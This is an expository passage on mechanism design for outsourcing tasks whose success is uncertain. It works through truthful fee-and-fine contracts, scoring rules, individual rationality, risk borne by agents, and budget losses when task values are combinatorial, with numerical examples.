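A centre that pays for results can put a price on reliability, but it cannot enforce a sharp minimum, even though that is a natural goal. Suppose it wants to hire the cheapest agent with a success probability of at least 0.9, and the cheapest qualified rival costs 100. The highest expected payment available to an agent would have to jump from zero just below 0.9 to 100 at 0.9, then stay at 100 up to certainty. Contracts that pay by result cannot produce this jump, because the expected payment from each one changes steadily with the probability of success. As Cai and colleagues explain, a single coin flip cannot distinguish a coin that lands heads with a given probability from one whose probability is very slightly lower.

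### Declarations that serve an agent equally well

The proof shows that an agent can never do better than by telling the truth, but other declarations may do just as well. Agent 3 could declare a success probability of 1.0 and a cost of 81 instead of its true 0.9 and 60. The centre uses a declaration only to calculate p̂V − ĉ, which is 129 in both cases (210 − 81 and 189 − 60). Agent 3 would therefore get the same contract and the same expected utility of 19, and its rivals would face the same fee. The two declarations would be equivalent whatever the other agents declared.

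Declaring a probability of 1.0 and a cost of 60 also leaves agent 3 with 19, but this lie is riskier because it raises agent 3's declared value to 150. If a rival worth 140 entered, agent 3 would win, pay a fee of 140 and expect to lose 11. A false declaration is as safe as the truth only if it leaves p̂V − ĉ unchanged.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) calls a payment scheme truthful if no false report does better than the truth, and strictly truthful if every false report does worse. The single-task mechanism is truthful but not strictly truthful, because some false reports do as well as the truth. These ties do not harm the assignment, since the centre needs only pV − c to find the best agent. They matter if the centre wants to use the declared probabilities for something else, such as deciding whether to arrange a backup, because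 an agent that declares certain success may fail one time in ten and has no reason to correct the figure.

Economists have found similar summaries in other auctions. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, study buyers who announce in advance how they will weigh price against other features of an offer. Many American states have used such auctions for road construction, ranking offers by cost and completion time, with a price on each day of disruption. A supplier may know many things about its costs that the buyer does not, such as the cost of a basic job and the cost of speeding it up. Asker and Cantillon show that if price enters the buyer's formula linearly, a single number, the supplier's pseudotype, can replace all of them in the analysis. The pseudotype is the largest surplus the supplier can generate by the buyer's announced weights, minus its costs. The quantity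 pV − c plays the same role here, although a road builder chooses how fast to work while an agent cannot choose its p.

The number that determines an agent's incentives depends on the kind of contract. In the model of Bollini and colleagues, the centre rewards success and never fines failure, so the relevant number is c/p, the smallest reward for success that makes an attempt worthwhile. This is 60 for agent 1, about 67 for agent 3 and 100 for agent 2, so a reward of 65 would attract only agent 1.

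### The link to proper scoring rules

The problem of eliciting honest probabilities is older than this model. A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability it reported and the outcome. The rule is proper if the forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected payment.

A standard example is the quadratic rule, which pays 2p̂ − p̂² if the event happens and −p̂² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.9 expects a payment of 0.81 from reporting 0.9, but 0.80 from reporting 0.8 or 1.

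For any fixed report p̂, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability p. Under the quadratic rule, these lines are the tangents to the curve p². The curve bends upwards, so it lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. A forecaster with true probability p therefore expects a score of p² from reporting p and a lower score from reporting anything else. The same construction works for any convex curve, and the rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight parts.

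*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) applies this idea to menus of contracts. In its model, a regulator decides whether to approve proposals such as new drugs. The regulator would like to apply a stricter statistical test to doubtful drugs than to promising ones, but only the company knows the probability q that its drug is ineffective. The regulator therefore offers a menu of contracts, each specifying what the company pays for the trial, the reward for approval and the strength of evidence that approval requires.

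A company's expected profit from a given contract is a straight line in q. Shi and colleagues prove that each type of company picks the contract meant for it exactly when these lines are tangent to a strictly convex, falling curve that never goes below zero. The curve's height at q is the expected profit of a company of type q. A company's choice of contract reveals its q, just as a forecaster's report reveals a belief, so the menu works as a strictly proper scoring rule. However, the regulator sees only the result of the trial and not whether the drug works, so it has less control over the payoffs than someone who scores a weather forecast.

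The same picture explains the ties in the single-task mechanism. For an agent with a cost of 60 and a fee of 110, the expected utility from telling the truth is zero for any success probability p up to about 0.81, then rises in a straight line to 40 at p = 1. This graph is convex, so lying never helps. Its two straight pieces correspond to the two items on the agent's menu. The flat piece is doing nothing, and the rising piece is the contract that pays the agent 100 on success and charges it 110 on failure. Agents with success probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 both take the contract. In the model of Shi and colleagues, the curve bends everywhere, so two companies with different beliefs never choose the same item.

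In the coupon auction that Cai and colleagues design, the winner pays a fee set by its best rival and receives a score from a proper scoring rule built on the curve g. When g(p) = pV, the auction becomes the single-task mechanism. Every tangent to g is then the line itself, so the score is V after a success and zero after a failure, whatever probability the agent declared. The scoring rule is only weakly proper in this case, because all forecasts earn the same score.

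Adding a better scoring rule to a bad payment rule does not solve the original problem, because an agent's report also affects whether it gets the task. In the earlier example with V = 300, agent 1 gained 80 by declaring p = 1. If the centre kept the payments based on declared probabilities and added k times the quadratic score for the winner, agent 1 would receive an extra k when it succeeded and lose k when it failed. With a true probability of 0.5, these would average zero, so agent 1 would still gain 80 by lying, however large k was.

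The auction of Cai and colleagues avoids this by using the same curve for the score and the choice of winner. It also gives the centre a way to break ties over the success probability. In the example with V = 210, suppose the centre ranks agents by p̂V + 10p̂² − ĉ instead of p̂V − ĉ. Agent 3 still wins, with a value of 137.1 against 120 for agent 2. If it is honest, it receives 99.9 on success and pays 128.1 on failure, for an expected utility of 17.1. If it declares a probability of 1.0 and a cost of 81, it still wins, but its expected utility falls to 17.0, so it now has a small but definite reason to report its true probability. Its declared cost still affects only whether it wins.

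This precision makes the assignment less efficient. An agent with a success probability of 0.6 and a cost of 10 would bring an expected welfare of 116, compared with 110 for agent 2. Under the new ranking, it would score 119.6 and agent 2 would score 120, so agent 2 would get the task. A smaller multiple of p̂² would reduce the possible loss of welfare, but it would also weaken the agent's reason to report its exact probability.

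## What non-negative expected utility promises an agent

The contract that keeps agent 3 honest also exposes it to a large loss. If its attempt fails, it has spent 60 on the work and owes the centre 110. Individual rationality is meant to ensure that an honest agent would still accept such a contract. It guarantees the agent non-negative utility on average, so its value to the agent depends on what the average is taken over.

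### The definition

To state the condition of Porter and colleagues exactly, write U(a, b; θ) for the expected utility of an agent with true type θ, as in the proof of the revelation principle, with a now standing for its declaration and b for the declarations of the others. For each agent,

U(θ, b; θ) ≥ 0 for every true type θ and every b.

The type θ appears twice, as the agent's true type and as its report, because the promise covers only agents that report honestly. The mechanism is therefore individually rational even though agent 1 expects to lose 54 if it wins the task by claiming it is certain to succeed.

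The condition must hold for every true type, so the centre cannot leave unusual contractors with an expected loss, even if typical ones do well. It must also hold for every b, so an honest agent does not have to trust its rivals. If agent 2 falsely claims to be worth 125, agent 3 wins at a fee of 125 and expects to gain 4. If agent 2 claims to be worth 140, agent 3 does not get the task and gets zero utility. No claim by a rival can push agent 3's expected utility below zero. The rivals' true types do not matter, because agent 3's payment depends only on their declarations and its own result.

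The averaging is inside U. It covers the agent's own success and failure, weighted by its true p, so for an honest winner the condition is

p · r(1) + (1 − p) · r(0) − c ≥ 0.

An expected utility of exactly zero satisfies individual rationality. Suppose a fourth agent arrives with the same type as agent 3. Whichever of the two gets the task now pays a fee of 129, so it gains 21 if it succeeds and loses 189 if it fails. The condition holds even though the winner takes a 10% chance of losing 189 for an expected gain of zero.

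### Why the single-task mechanism satisfies it

Let W* be the highest expected welfare the centre can achieve when agent i is available, calculated from agent i's true type and the others' declarations. An honest agent's expected utility is

W* − W*(−i).

If the agent wins, W* equals its own pV − c, and the formula gives the expected utility found earlier. If it loses, the best assignment does not involve it, so the formula's two terms are equal and the agent's expected utility is zero.

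It remains to show that W* cannot be smaller than W*(−i). When agent i is present, the centre can still do everything it could do without agent i, because it can give agent i no work. Adding agent i therefore cannot lower the best attainable welfare. In the running example, agent 3 raises it from 110 to 129 and expects to gain 19. Agents 1 and 2 do not raise it, so their expected gain is zero.

The proof relies on the centre choosing the best assignment. Suppose the centre kept the same payment rule but gave the task to agent 2 because they had worked together before. Agent 2 would owe a fee of 129 for a task worth 110 when agent 2 performs it, so it would expect to lose 19 despite having told the truth.

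Individual rationality also requires that any sum the centre adds to an agent's payment, win or lose, be at least zero. Truthfulness alone would allow a negative sum, since adding it doesn't affect the agent's incentives. However, an agent that has no chance of success and would incur a cost by trying never gets the task, so a negative sum would leave it with a loss. The single-task mechanism sets the sum at zero, which makes it the cheapest way for the centre to get honest reports and an efficient assignment from agents who are free not to take part.

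### Four moments at which to judge a mechanism

An agent might ask whether taking part is worthwhile before it knows its own type, after learning its type, after learning everyone's type, or after the work is over, and the answers can differ. For a numerical example of the first two cases, assume again that each agent's expected welfare is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, independently of the others'. The table gives the utility of honest agents in the single-task mechanism.

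| Moment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent knows its type yet | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Each agent knows only its own type | 3.5 | 11.1 | 17.9 |
| All types are known, but not the outcome | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| The outcome is known | 0 | 0 | 40 or −170 |

Each figure in the first three rows is an average of the possible figures in the row below. A guarantee that holds at one moment therefore also holds at every earlier moment, but it may fail later.

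Whether an agent is willing to take part can depend on what it knows when it decides. Suppose the centre charges every agent 10 for taking part, whether or not it gets the task. Before they know their types, all three agents would agree, since each still expects to gain 6.7. Once each agent knows its own type, agent 1 expects to lose 6.5 and stays out, while agent 2 expects to gain 1.1 and enters. Agent 2 would have stayed out too if it had also known agent 3's type.

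Economists faced the same issue when they tried to define efficiency for people with private information. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six definitions, which differ in when they evaluate welfare and whether they account for incentive constraints. They also give an example of a rule that is efficient given those constraints but that everyone involved might still reject.

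Porter and colleagues' definition gives a guarantee at the third moment. This guarantee is slightly stronger than the table suggests, because it also holds when the other agents lie. The definition does not use a distribution of types, so the centre and the agents do not need to agree on one.

The usual names for these moments can mislead. Economists call the first *ex ante* and the second *interim*, but they use *ex post* for both the third and the fourth. For tasks that depend on one another, Porter and colleagues define "ex-post individual rationality" to mean that an honest agent's expected utility is at least zero whatever the types are, provided the others are honest too. This expectation still averages over success and failure, and they stress that agents may end up losing, so an agent can still regret taking part. Their 2002 paper, however, uses "ex post utility" for what an agent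 has once the outcome is known.

The fourth moment matters because people can sometimes quit late. Compte and Jehiel, in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, point out that parties may be able to quit after signing a contract as well as before, as most employees can. If a contractor could quit after failing and not pay the fine, agent 3's contract would in effect pay 100 for success and nothing for failure, and its expected utility would rise from 19 to 30. But agent 1 could then lie to get a contract paying 81 for success and nothing for failure, with an expected gain of 10.5, so truthful reporting would no longer be its best response.

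A right to quit at an earlier stage does less damage but also gives the agent less protection. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies an agent that acts over many steps and can decline any of them. If it declines, it receives no payment for that step and bears no further cost. Refusing therefore always guarantees zero, so the paper can leave out the participation condition. Agent 3 can refuse the task in the same way, but it learns that it has failed only after spending 60.

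A deposit would stop agents from leaving without paying. Agent 3 would hand over 110 before starting and receive 210 if it succeeded. Only the timing of the payments would change, but an agent would need 110 in cash to accept the contract.

### The agent carries all the risk

Under the single-task contract, the centre gets 110 whether or not agent 3 succeeds. If agent 3 succeeds, the centre has a task worth 210 and pays 100. If agent 3 fails, the centre has no task but collects a fine of 110. A fixed payment of 79 would give both sides the same average payoffs but put the risk on the centre.

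| | Success (probability 0.9) | Failure (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task contract: agent 3 | 40 | −170 | 19 |
| Single-task contract: centre | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Fixed payment of 79: agent 3 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Fixed payment of 79: centre | 131 | −79 | 110 |

In general, the centre ends up with W*(−i) whether the task succeeds or fails. Porter and colleagues use this in their 2002 paper to prove that the centre never loses money on a single task.

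Leaving the agent with the risk of a loss is awkward when the centre is a large company and the agent a small contractor, since the company could absorb the loss more easily. But the centre cannot take on this risk without weakening the agent's incentive to be honest, because truthfulness and efficiency together determine the payments for success and failure. A non-negative average is also worth less to an agent that dislikes risk. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) notes that individual rationality would need a new definition for such agents.

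An honest winner can lose at most pV, because a failure costs it c + W*(−i) and it wins only if pV − c is at least W*(−i). For agent 3 this limit is 189, and its actual loss if it fails is 170. The loss can come very close to the full V when success is nearly certain. For an agent with a success probability of 0.99 and a cost of 97.9, pV − c would just match agent 2's. If it won, it would gain 2.1 by succeeding and lose 207.9 by failing.

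Stronger competition increases the possible loss. Without rivals, agent 3 would pay no fee and could lose only the 60 it spends on the work. With agents 1 and 2 present, it can lose 170, and with a rival of its own type, it can lose 189. Porter and colleagues warn in the 2002 paper that payments or fines may be very large, especially when the chosen agent is far more efficient than the others. For a single task, this efficiency gap explains large rewards but not large fines, because an agent far ahead of its rivals pays a small fee and receives most of V. The largest fines fall on agents that narrowly beat strong competitors.

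Repeating the contract helps in the long run, but not at first. Suppose agent 3 attempts a series of tasks on the same terms, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. After n tasks with k failures, its net gain is 40n − 210k, so it has a net loss if more than about 19% of the tasks fail.

| Tasks | Expected total gain | Failures that put agent 3 behind | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
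| 1 | 19 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 95 | 1 | 41% |
| 10 | 190 | 2 | 26% |
| 50 | 950 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 20 | 0.2% |

The agent's chance of a net loss rises at first because the profit from a few successes does not cover one failure. For example, five tasks with one failure bring in 160 and cost 170. The agent can rely on the average only over dozens of tasks, when the share of failures becomes predictable enough.

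Even then, the failures must be independent and the agent must have enough money to keep going. If a single faulty machine could ruin all 100 attempts at once, the agent's chance of losing money overall would still be 10%, and the possible loss would be 17,000. An agent with savings of 150 could not pay for a failure on its first attempt. Porter and colleagues acknowledge in the 2008 paper that large losses could damage business relationships and lead to lawsuits.

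### An agent that misjudges its own reliability

The promise uses the agent's true p, while the agent can declare only what it believes. If agent 3 believes its success probability is 0.9, it declares 0.9 and accepts the contract that follows. Its actual expected utility is 210p − 170, which is zero at

p = 170/210 = 17/21, or about 0.81.

If agent 3's true success probability is 0.8, it expects to lose 2. Had it known this, it would have declared 0.8, and the centre would have valued it at 108 and hired agent 2. The honest mistake therefore costs agent 3 as much as a deliberate lie. Each further percentage point of overconfidence costs another 2.1.

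An agent that underestimates its probability of success never loses anything by it, but it can forgo more than it would lose by overestimating. If agent 3 believes its probability is 0.8 when it is actually 0.9, it does not get the task and forgoes an expected gain of 19. It never learns that it was wrong, because it never attempts the task.

Uncertainty about p does not by itself harm a risk-neutral agent, because expected utility is linear in p and the agent needs only the correct average. Suppose agent 3 knows only that its success probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. Its expected utility is −2 in the first case and 40 in the second, which averages 19, the same as if it knew that p was 0.9.

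Getting the average right may be hard, because competition favours agents that overrate themselves. Suppose five agents all have a cost of 60 and a true success probability of 0.8. None of them knows this probability, and each relies on a rough estimate that is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. The estimates are right on average. But with a probability of 13/16, at least two agents estimate 0.9, and the winner then pays a fee of 129 for a task worth 108 to it. In the other cases the fee is only 87. Overall, the winner can expect to lose about 13. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. An agent can avoid it by adjusting its estimate towards the typical success probability of contractors like itself, but only if it knows what that is.

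The agent must also estimate the probability of the right event. In the film example of Ramchurn and colleagues, the p that determines PoorRender's utility is the probability that the film company will accept its images. If PoorRender instead used the probability that it meets its own standard, it could expect a profit and make a loss, even if it knew that probability exactly.

When agents judge their prospects by their own beliefs, a mechanism can appear individually rational to all of them while creating nothing of value. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two events, A and B. Agent 1 thinks A has a probability of 3/4 and B 1/4, and agent 2 thinks the reverse. Each pays the mechanism 13 at the start. If A happens, agent 2 pays agent 1 20. If only B happens, agent 1 pays agent 2 64, which is worth half as much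 because it comes later.

Agent 1 values these side payments at 3/4 × 20 − 1/16 × 32 = 13, which equals what it paid. Agent 2 also values them at −1/4 × 20 + 9/16 × 32 = 13. Both are willing to take part, although the side payments only move money between them and the mechanism keeps 26 in every case. They would be just as willing if all the sums were a thousand times larger. Sompolinsky and colleagues therefore also limit the revenue they count when comparing mechanisms to the value that the mechanism's decisions could create under beliefs within the range the agents hold.

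The single-task mechanism lets an agent bet on itself, though it does not arrange bets between agents. If agent 3 is overconfident, it pays 110 for something worth less than that to it, and the centre receives the 110 either way.

### Can the centre rule out losses?

The simplest idea is to abolish fines, which are negative payments from the principal to the agent. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* calls this condition limited liability and treats it separately from individual rationality. Neither condition implies the other. Agent 3's contract is individually rational but includes a fine. A contract that paid it 50 for success and nothing for failure would satisfy limited liability, but agent 3 would expect to lose 15. Even without fines, an agent can lose the cost of a failed attempt.

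If agents who don't get the task receive nothing, banning fines also restores the incentive to exaggerate one's chance of success, because an unreliable agent with no costs can't end up worse off by getting the task.

The alternative is to keep the contract and also pay every agent a flat sum, whether or not it gets the task. No agent can influence this sum, so the mechanism stays truthful. Porter and colleagues suggest in the 2008 paper that the sum should equal the highest cost the agent could have, given the other declarations. For agent 3 this is 100, because an agent with a higher cost could not match the 110 that agent 2 offers. But with a sum of 100, agent 3 would still lose 70 after a failure. The sum has to cover both the cost and the fine, which can total 100 + 110 = 210, or V. The total is V whatever the fee, because a winner's highest cost is V − W*(−i) and its fine is W*(−i).

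With a flat payment of 210 to each agent, no agent can lose. Agent 3 ends up with 250 after a success and 40 after a failure, and agents 1 and 2 receive 210 for doing nothing. The flat payments cost the centre 630. It gets 110 from its contract with agent 3, so it loses 520 on a task worth at most 210. Each further agent that registers costs it another 210, even if that agent could not do the work. Porter and colleagues call such payments "unacceptably high".

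The centre cannot save money by paying the flat sum only to the winner, because winning would then be worth 210 more than losing. Agent 1, which expected to lose 54 by lying to win the task, would now expect to gain 156. Paying everyone a smaller sum would not rule out all losses, since a highly reliable agent that wins narrowly can lose almost 210. The centre could pay each agent 189 instead if it were sure that none had more than a 90% chance of success.

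Sellers face a related choice when they want to protect buyers from regret. In *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex Post Participation Constraints*, Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub study buyers who learn more about a product's value to them after first dealing with the seller. The seller must ensure that they don't regret the purchase once they know that value. In online advertising, for example, publishers often charge nothing upfront and collect money only when a transaction occurs. The paper finds conditions under which the seller does best not to distinguish between buyers by what they knew at the start. In the single-task mechanism, too, the possible loss separates reliable agents from unreliable ones.

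Porter and colleagues write that they do not know how to minimise the risk agents face in their basic model, although they can limit it if the centre can check costs after the work.

### When staying out is not worth zero

Ramchurn and colleagues describe individual rationality as agents doing better by taking part than by opting out. Comparing an agent's utility with zero also assumes that an agent that opts out gets nothing. A contractor who could earn more from other customers may decline an expected gain of 19.

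The centre's best response depends on when the agent gives up its alternative. Suppose agent 3 could earn 10 from another customer, but only if it does not get the task. The mechanism then needs no change, because the lost income is part of the cost of the attempt. Agent 3 declares a cost of 70, the centre values its attempt at 119, and it wins with an expected utility of 9 beyond what it could have earned elsewhere. If the other job paid 25, agent 3 would declare 85 and lose to agent 2, which is efficient because agent 3's time is worth more to the other customer.

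The outcome is different if the agent has to turn down the other job just to take part, perhaps because it must keep the week free while the centre decides. An honest agent 3 would then stay out rather than give up 25 for an expected 19. The centre would hire agent 2 at a fee of 75 and receive 75 instead of 110. It could keep agent 3 by paying it a flat 25, but if it does not know who has a good alternative, it has to pay all three agents, spending 75 to avoid losing 35. The problem is worse if the best contractors also have the best alternatives, because they then leave first.

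Staying out can also be worth less than zero to an agent if other people's work harms it. In Porter and colleagues' single-task model, an agent without a task does not care who does the work, but Zhao and colleagues allow agents to care. In their ridesharing example, Bob would rather Tom did not give Alice a lift, because Tom and Alice might discuss Alice and Bob's joint business plans.

They extend the payment rule to such settings and prove that the mechanism is individually rational if and only if an agent without a task never has a negative value for what the others do. The condition is sufficient because the assignment that is best for the others when agent i is absent is still available when agent i joins. Agent i has no task in it and, by the condition, is not harmed by it, so the assignment is worth at least as much as before. The best assignment with agent i present is at least as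 good, so agent i's expected utility, which is the difference its presence makes to total welfare, cannot be negative. The condition is also necessary. If some assignment harms an agent that has no task in it, the others can have types that make this assignment the best one with or without the agent. The agent then receives no payment and suffers the harm.

Suppose agent 1's office is next to agent 3's workshop, and agent 1 loses 10 from the noise whenever agent 3 works. Total welfare from hiring agent 3 falls to 119, still more than the 110 from hiring agent 2, so agent 3 gets the task. Agent 1 receives no payment and has a utility of −10. If agent 1 would lose 30 from the noise, the centre hires agent 2 instead. Agent 1 must then pay 19, because the others get 110 but could have had 129 without agent 1, and its utility is −19.

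Both results violate individual rationality as Zhao and colleagues define it, but agent 1 has no reason to stay out. If it stayed out, agent 3 would get the task anyway, and agent 1 would lose 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. An agent may therefore participate voluntarily even when its expected utility is below zero, because it cannot escape the harm by leaving.

Zhao and colleagues define individual rationality as a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents report, but their proof assumes those reports are true. This difference does not matter when an agent's utility depends only on its own success. If it also depends on whether another agent succeeds, a false claim by that agent can leave an honest agent with an expected loss.

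## Several independent tasks and the centre's budget

In the single-task mechanism, the centre ends up with W*(−i) whether the winner succeeds or fails, so it never loses money. If a centre with several tasks values each one separately, it can keep this property along with truthfulness, individual rationality and efficiency. But if some tasks are worth having only together, no mechanism can guarantee all four properties.

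### One payment rule for many tasks

For several tasks, Porter and colleagues begin with the case where an agent's costs add up, attempts succeed or fail independently, and the centre's value for a set of completed tasks is the sum of their separate values. The centre chooses the assignment with the highest declared expected welfare and pays agent i

(the others' expected welfare, given which tasks agent i completed) − W*(−i).

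"The others" include the centre, so their welfare is the centre's value from all completed tasks minus the other agents' costs. The centre counts each of agent i's tasks at its actual value, which is zero if the task fails, and estimates the rest from the other agents' declarations. Porter and colleagues call this rule MultipleTask.

In their example, a company wants to outsource two independent projects, SA and SB, and has two possible contractors, A1 and A2.

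| Project | Value V | Contractor | Cost c | Success probability p | pV − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 300 | A1 | 100 | 0.8 | 140 |
| SA | 300 | A2 | 80 | 0.7 | 130 |
| SB | 200 | A1 | 100 | 0.8 | 60 |
| SB | 200 | A2 | 90 | 0.9 | 90 |

The best assignment gives SA to A1 and SB to A2, for an expected welfare of 230. Without A1, the company would give both projects to A2, for an expected welfare of 220.

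If A1 completes SA, the company has 300 from that project and expects another 180 from SB, which costs A2 90. The others' expected welfare is then 390, so A1 receives 390 − 220 = 170. If A1 fails, the others' expected welfare is only 90, so A1 pays a fine of 130. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 170 − 0.2 × 130 − 100 = 10, which is also the amount A1 adds to expected welfare. The same calculation for A2 gives a payment of 140 on success, a fine of 60 on failure and an expected utility of 30.

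The company would get the same contracts by running the single-task mechanism once for each project. For SA, A1's only rival is worth 130, so A1 receives 300 − 130 = 170 if it succeeds and pays 130 if it fails. A2's result on SB does not affect A1's pay.

### Why the centre never loses

As in the single-task mechanism, an honest agent expects to gain exactly what it adds to total expected welfare, so MultipleTask is also truthful, individually rational and efficient.

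The centre's own guarantee needs a new argument:

1. Let V(i) be the total value of the tasks that agent i actually completed. Because values add up, the others' expected welfare is V(i) + R(i), where R(i) is what it would be if nobody did agent i's tasks and the rest of the assignment stayed the same.
2. Agent i's payment is therefore V(i) + R(i) − W*(−i), and the centre keeps V(i) minus this payment, which is W*(−i) − R(i).
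3. The centre could have used the assignment behind R(i) if agent i had never come, since agent i does nothing in it. R(i) therefore cannot exceed W*(−i), the best the centre could have done without agent i.
4. The centre thus never loses on any single agent, so it never loses overall.

In the example, R is 90 for A1 and 140 for A2, so the company keeps 220 − 90 = 130 from its dealings with A1 and 200 − 140 = 60 from its dealings with A2. These amounts do not depend on which projects succeed.

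| Completed projects | Probability | Company's value | Paid to A1 | Paid to A2 | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA and SB | 0.72 | 500 | 170 | 140 | 190 |
| SA only | 0.08 | 300 | 170 | −60 | 190 |
| SB only | 0.18 | 200 | −130 | 140 | 190 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0 | −130 | −60 | 190 |

This result is stronger than centre's rationality, because the centre cannot lose in any outcome, even if every agent lies. But the centre still needs cash. If both projects succeed, the company must pay 310, so it could not honour its contracts on a budget of 250, even though it would be 190 ahead counting the projects' value.

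In their 2002 version, Porter and colleagues note that the result also holds when an agent's costs and success probabilities depend on which tasks it does together. The proof requires only that the centre's value for several completed tasks is the sum of its values for each. Suppose A2 would save 60 by using the same team for both projects. Its total cost would be 110, and giving it both projects would yield 390 − 110 = 280. A2 would then receive the value of whatever it completed minus 200, and the company would keep 200 in every outcome. Two separate auctions could miss this saving.

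### Tasks that are worth something only together

Suppose two firms build a bridge from opposite banks. Half a bridge is worth nothing, so the centre's value for both halves is not the sum of two separate values. Porter and colleagues call such values combinatorial and prove that, when values are combinatorial, no mechanism can guarantee all four of truthfulness, individual rationality, efficiency and the centre's rationality.

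The proof uses two tasks that are worth 3 if both are completed and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 can do only task 1, and agent 2 can do only task 2. Each is certain to succeed at its task, at a cost of either 0 or 2. Suppose that both true costs are 0 and that some mechanism meets all four goals.

1. If agent 1 had a cost of 2, hiring both agents would still yield a welfare of 3 − 2 = 1. Efficiency therefore requires the centre to hire both when agent 1 declares a cost of 2 and agent 2 declares 0.
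2. By individual rationality, an agent 1 with a cost of 2 must then receive at least 2.
3. An agent 1 with a cost of 0 could also declare 2. It would get the same payment of at least 2 and would have no cost to cover.
4. To keep this agent honest, the centre must pay it at least 2 when it declares its true cost of 0.
5. The two agents are in the same position, so the centre must also pay agent 2 at least 2.
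6. The centre pays at least 4 for something worth 3. It loses at least 1, which violates centre's rationality.

Adding agents or tasks does not remove the conflict, so the theorem holds for two or more of each. An extra agent that always fails and has a cost of 1 per attempt would never get a task under an efficient mechanism, and individual rationality would prevent the centre from charging it to cover the loss. Extra tasks that are worth nothing do not help either.

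This conflict arises because each agent can prevent the centre from getting any value, so each can claim credit for the full value of 3. Random failure does not cause it, since both agents are certain to succeed at the only tasks they could usefully do. Porter and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because economists already knew that efficiency and a balanced budget often conflict.

### Six for a value of three

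MultipleTask remains truthful, individually rational and efficient when values are combinatorial, because the proofs of these three properties, unlike the proof of the centre's guarantee, do not split the centre's value into separate parts.

In the two-task example, the best welfare without agent 1 is zero. If agent 1 completes task 1, the others' expected welfare is 3, because agent 2 is certain to complete task 2 at no cost. Agent 1 therefore receives 3, and so does agent 2. The centre pays 6 in total for a value of 3, so it loses 3.

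This is more than the 4 in the impossibility proof, but a centre that cannot rule out other costs can pay little less. If agent 1's cost were 2.9, hiring both agents would still be efficient, so the centre would have to pay agent 1 at least 2.9. The same reasoning applies to any cost below 3, so if costs can take any such value, a truthful, individually rational and efficient mechanism has to pay each agent 3.

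MultipleTask loses money on average when the agents' contributions add up to more than W*, the highest expected welfare with all agents present. Each honest agent expects to gain its contribution, W* − W*(−i), and the centre gets the rest of W*. In the outsourcing example, W* is 230 and the contributions are 10 and 30, so the centre expects to keep 190. In the two-task example, W* is 3 and the contributions are 3 and 3, so the centre expects to lose 3.

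The possibility of failure changes when the centre loses money. Suppose each of the two agents succeeds only half the time, still at no cost. Both tasks succeed with probability 0.25, so expected welfare is 0.75, and each agent receives 1.5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If both succeed, the centre pays 3 for a value of 3 and breaks even. If only one succeeds, it pays 1.5 and receives no value. Its average loss is 0.75, smaller than before because there is less expected value for each agent to claim.

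### Which combinations cause a loss

Not every combinatorial value leads to a loss. In *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization*, Deng, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) study a buyer whose values have diminishing returns, meaning that each purchase adds less the more the buyer already has. They prove that if sellers always deliver, such a buyer using VCG payments never pays more in total than its purchases are worth.

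The proof shows that each seller's payment is at most what the buyer would lose if only that seller's item disappeared, because the buyer could respond to the seller's absence by keeping the other items. With diminishing returns, these losses add up to no more than the total value. In the bridge example they add up to twice the total value, because losing either half of the bridge destroys all the value.

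The same reasoning works on average when attempts can fail, but the centre can lose in some outcomes. Suppose two agents work on alternative designs, and the centre gets 10 if at least one succeeds. Attempts cost nothing, and each succeeds with probability 0.2. Under MultipleTask, an agent receives 8 for a success and nothing for a failure. If one agent succeeds, the centre gains 2. If both succeed, it pays 16 for a value of 10 and loses 6. The centre still gains 0.4 on average, so MultipleTask satisfies centre's rationality here as the 2008 paper defines it, but not under the stricter 2002 definition.

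The centre may have to pay a lot for a set of tasks that must all succeed, even when it has an alternative. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) gives an example with two routes between the same points: a single link that costs 1, and a chain of n links that cost nothing and each have a different owner. The VCG rule selects the chain and pays every owner 1, because removing any link would force the centre onto the other route. If the chain had five links and a route were worth 3 to the centre, it would pay 5 and lose 2, although the other route costs only 1.

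Changing the payment rule can reduce the centre's payments only to a limited extent. According to *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, any truthful auction for the cheapest route can pay at least n/2 times the cost of the best separate alternative, where n is the number of links in the cheapest route.

### Limiting the loss

The centre can avoid a loss if it gives up efficiency. In the two-task example, it could offer each agent 1.5 and go ahead only if both accept. Agents have no reason to lie, nobody who accepts can lose, and the centre pays exactly 3. But an agent with a cost of 2 would refuse, so the centre would miss a welfare gain of 1 whenever the other agent's cost was 0.

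Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, make a similar sacrifice for values with diminishing returns. They also cap total payments at the buyer's budget, which VCG payments can exceed even when the buyer makes a profit. The buyer starts by offering every seller the whole budget, then lowers its offers in rounds, and sellers who refuse an offer drop out. The mechanism is truthful and individually rational, and the buyer never exceeds its budget or pays more than its purchases are worth.

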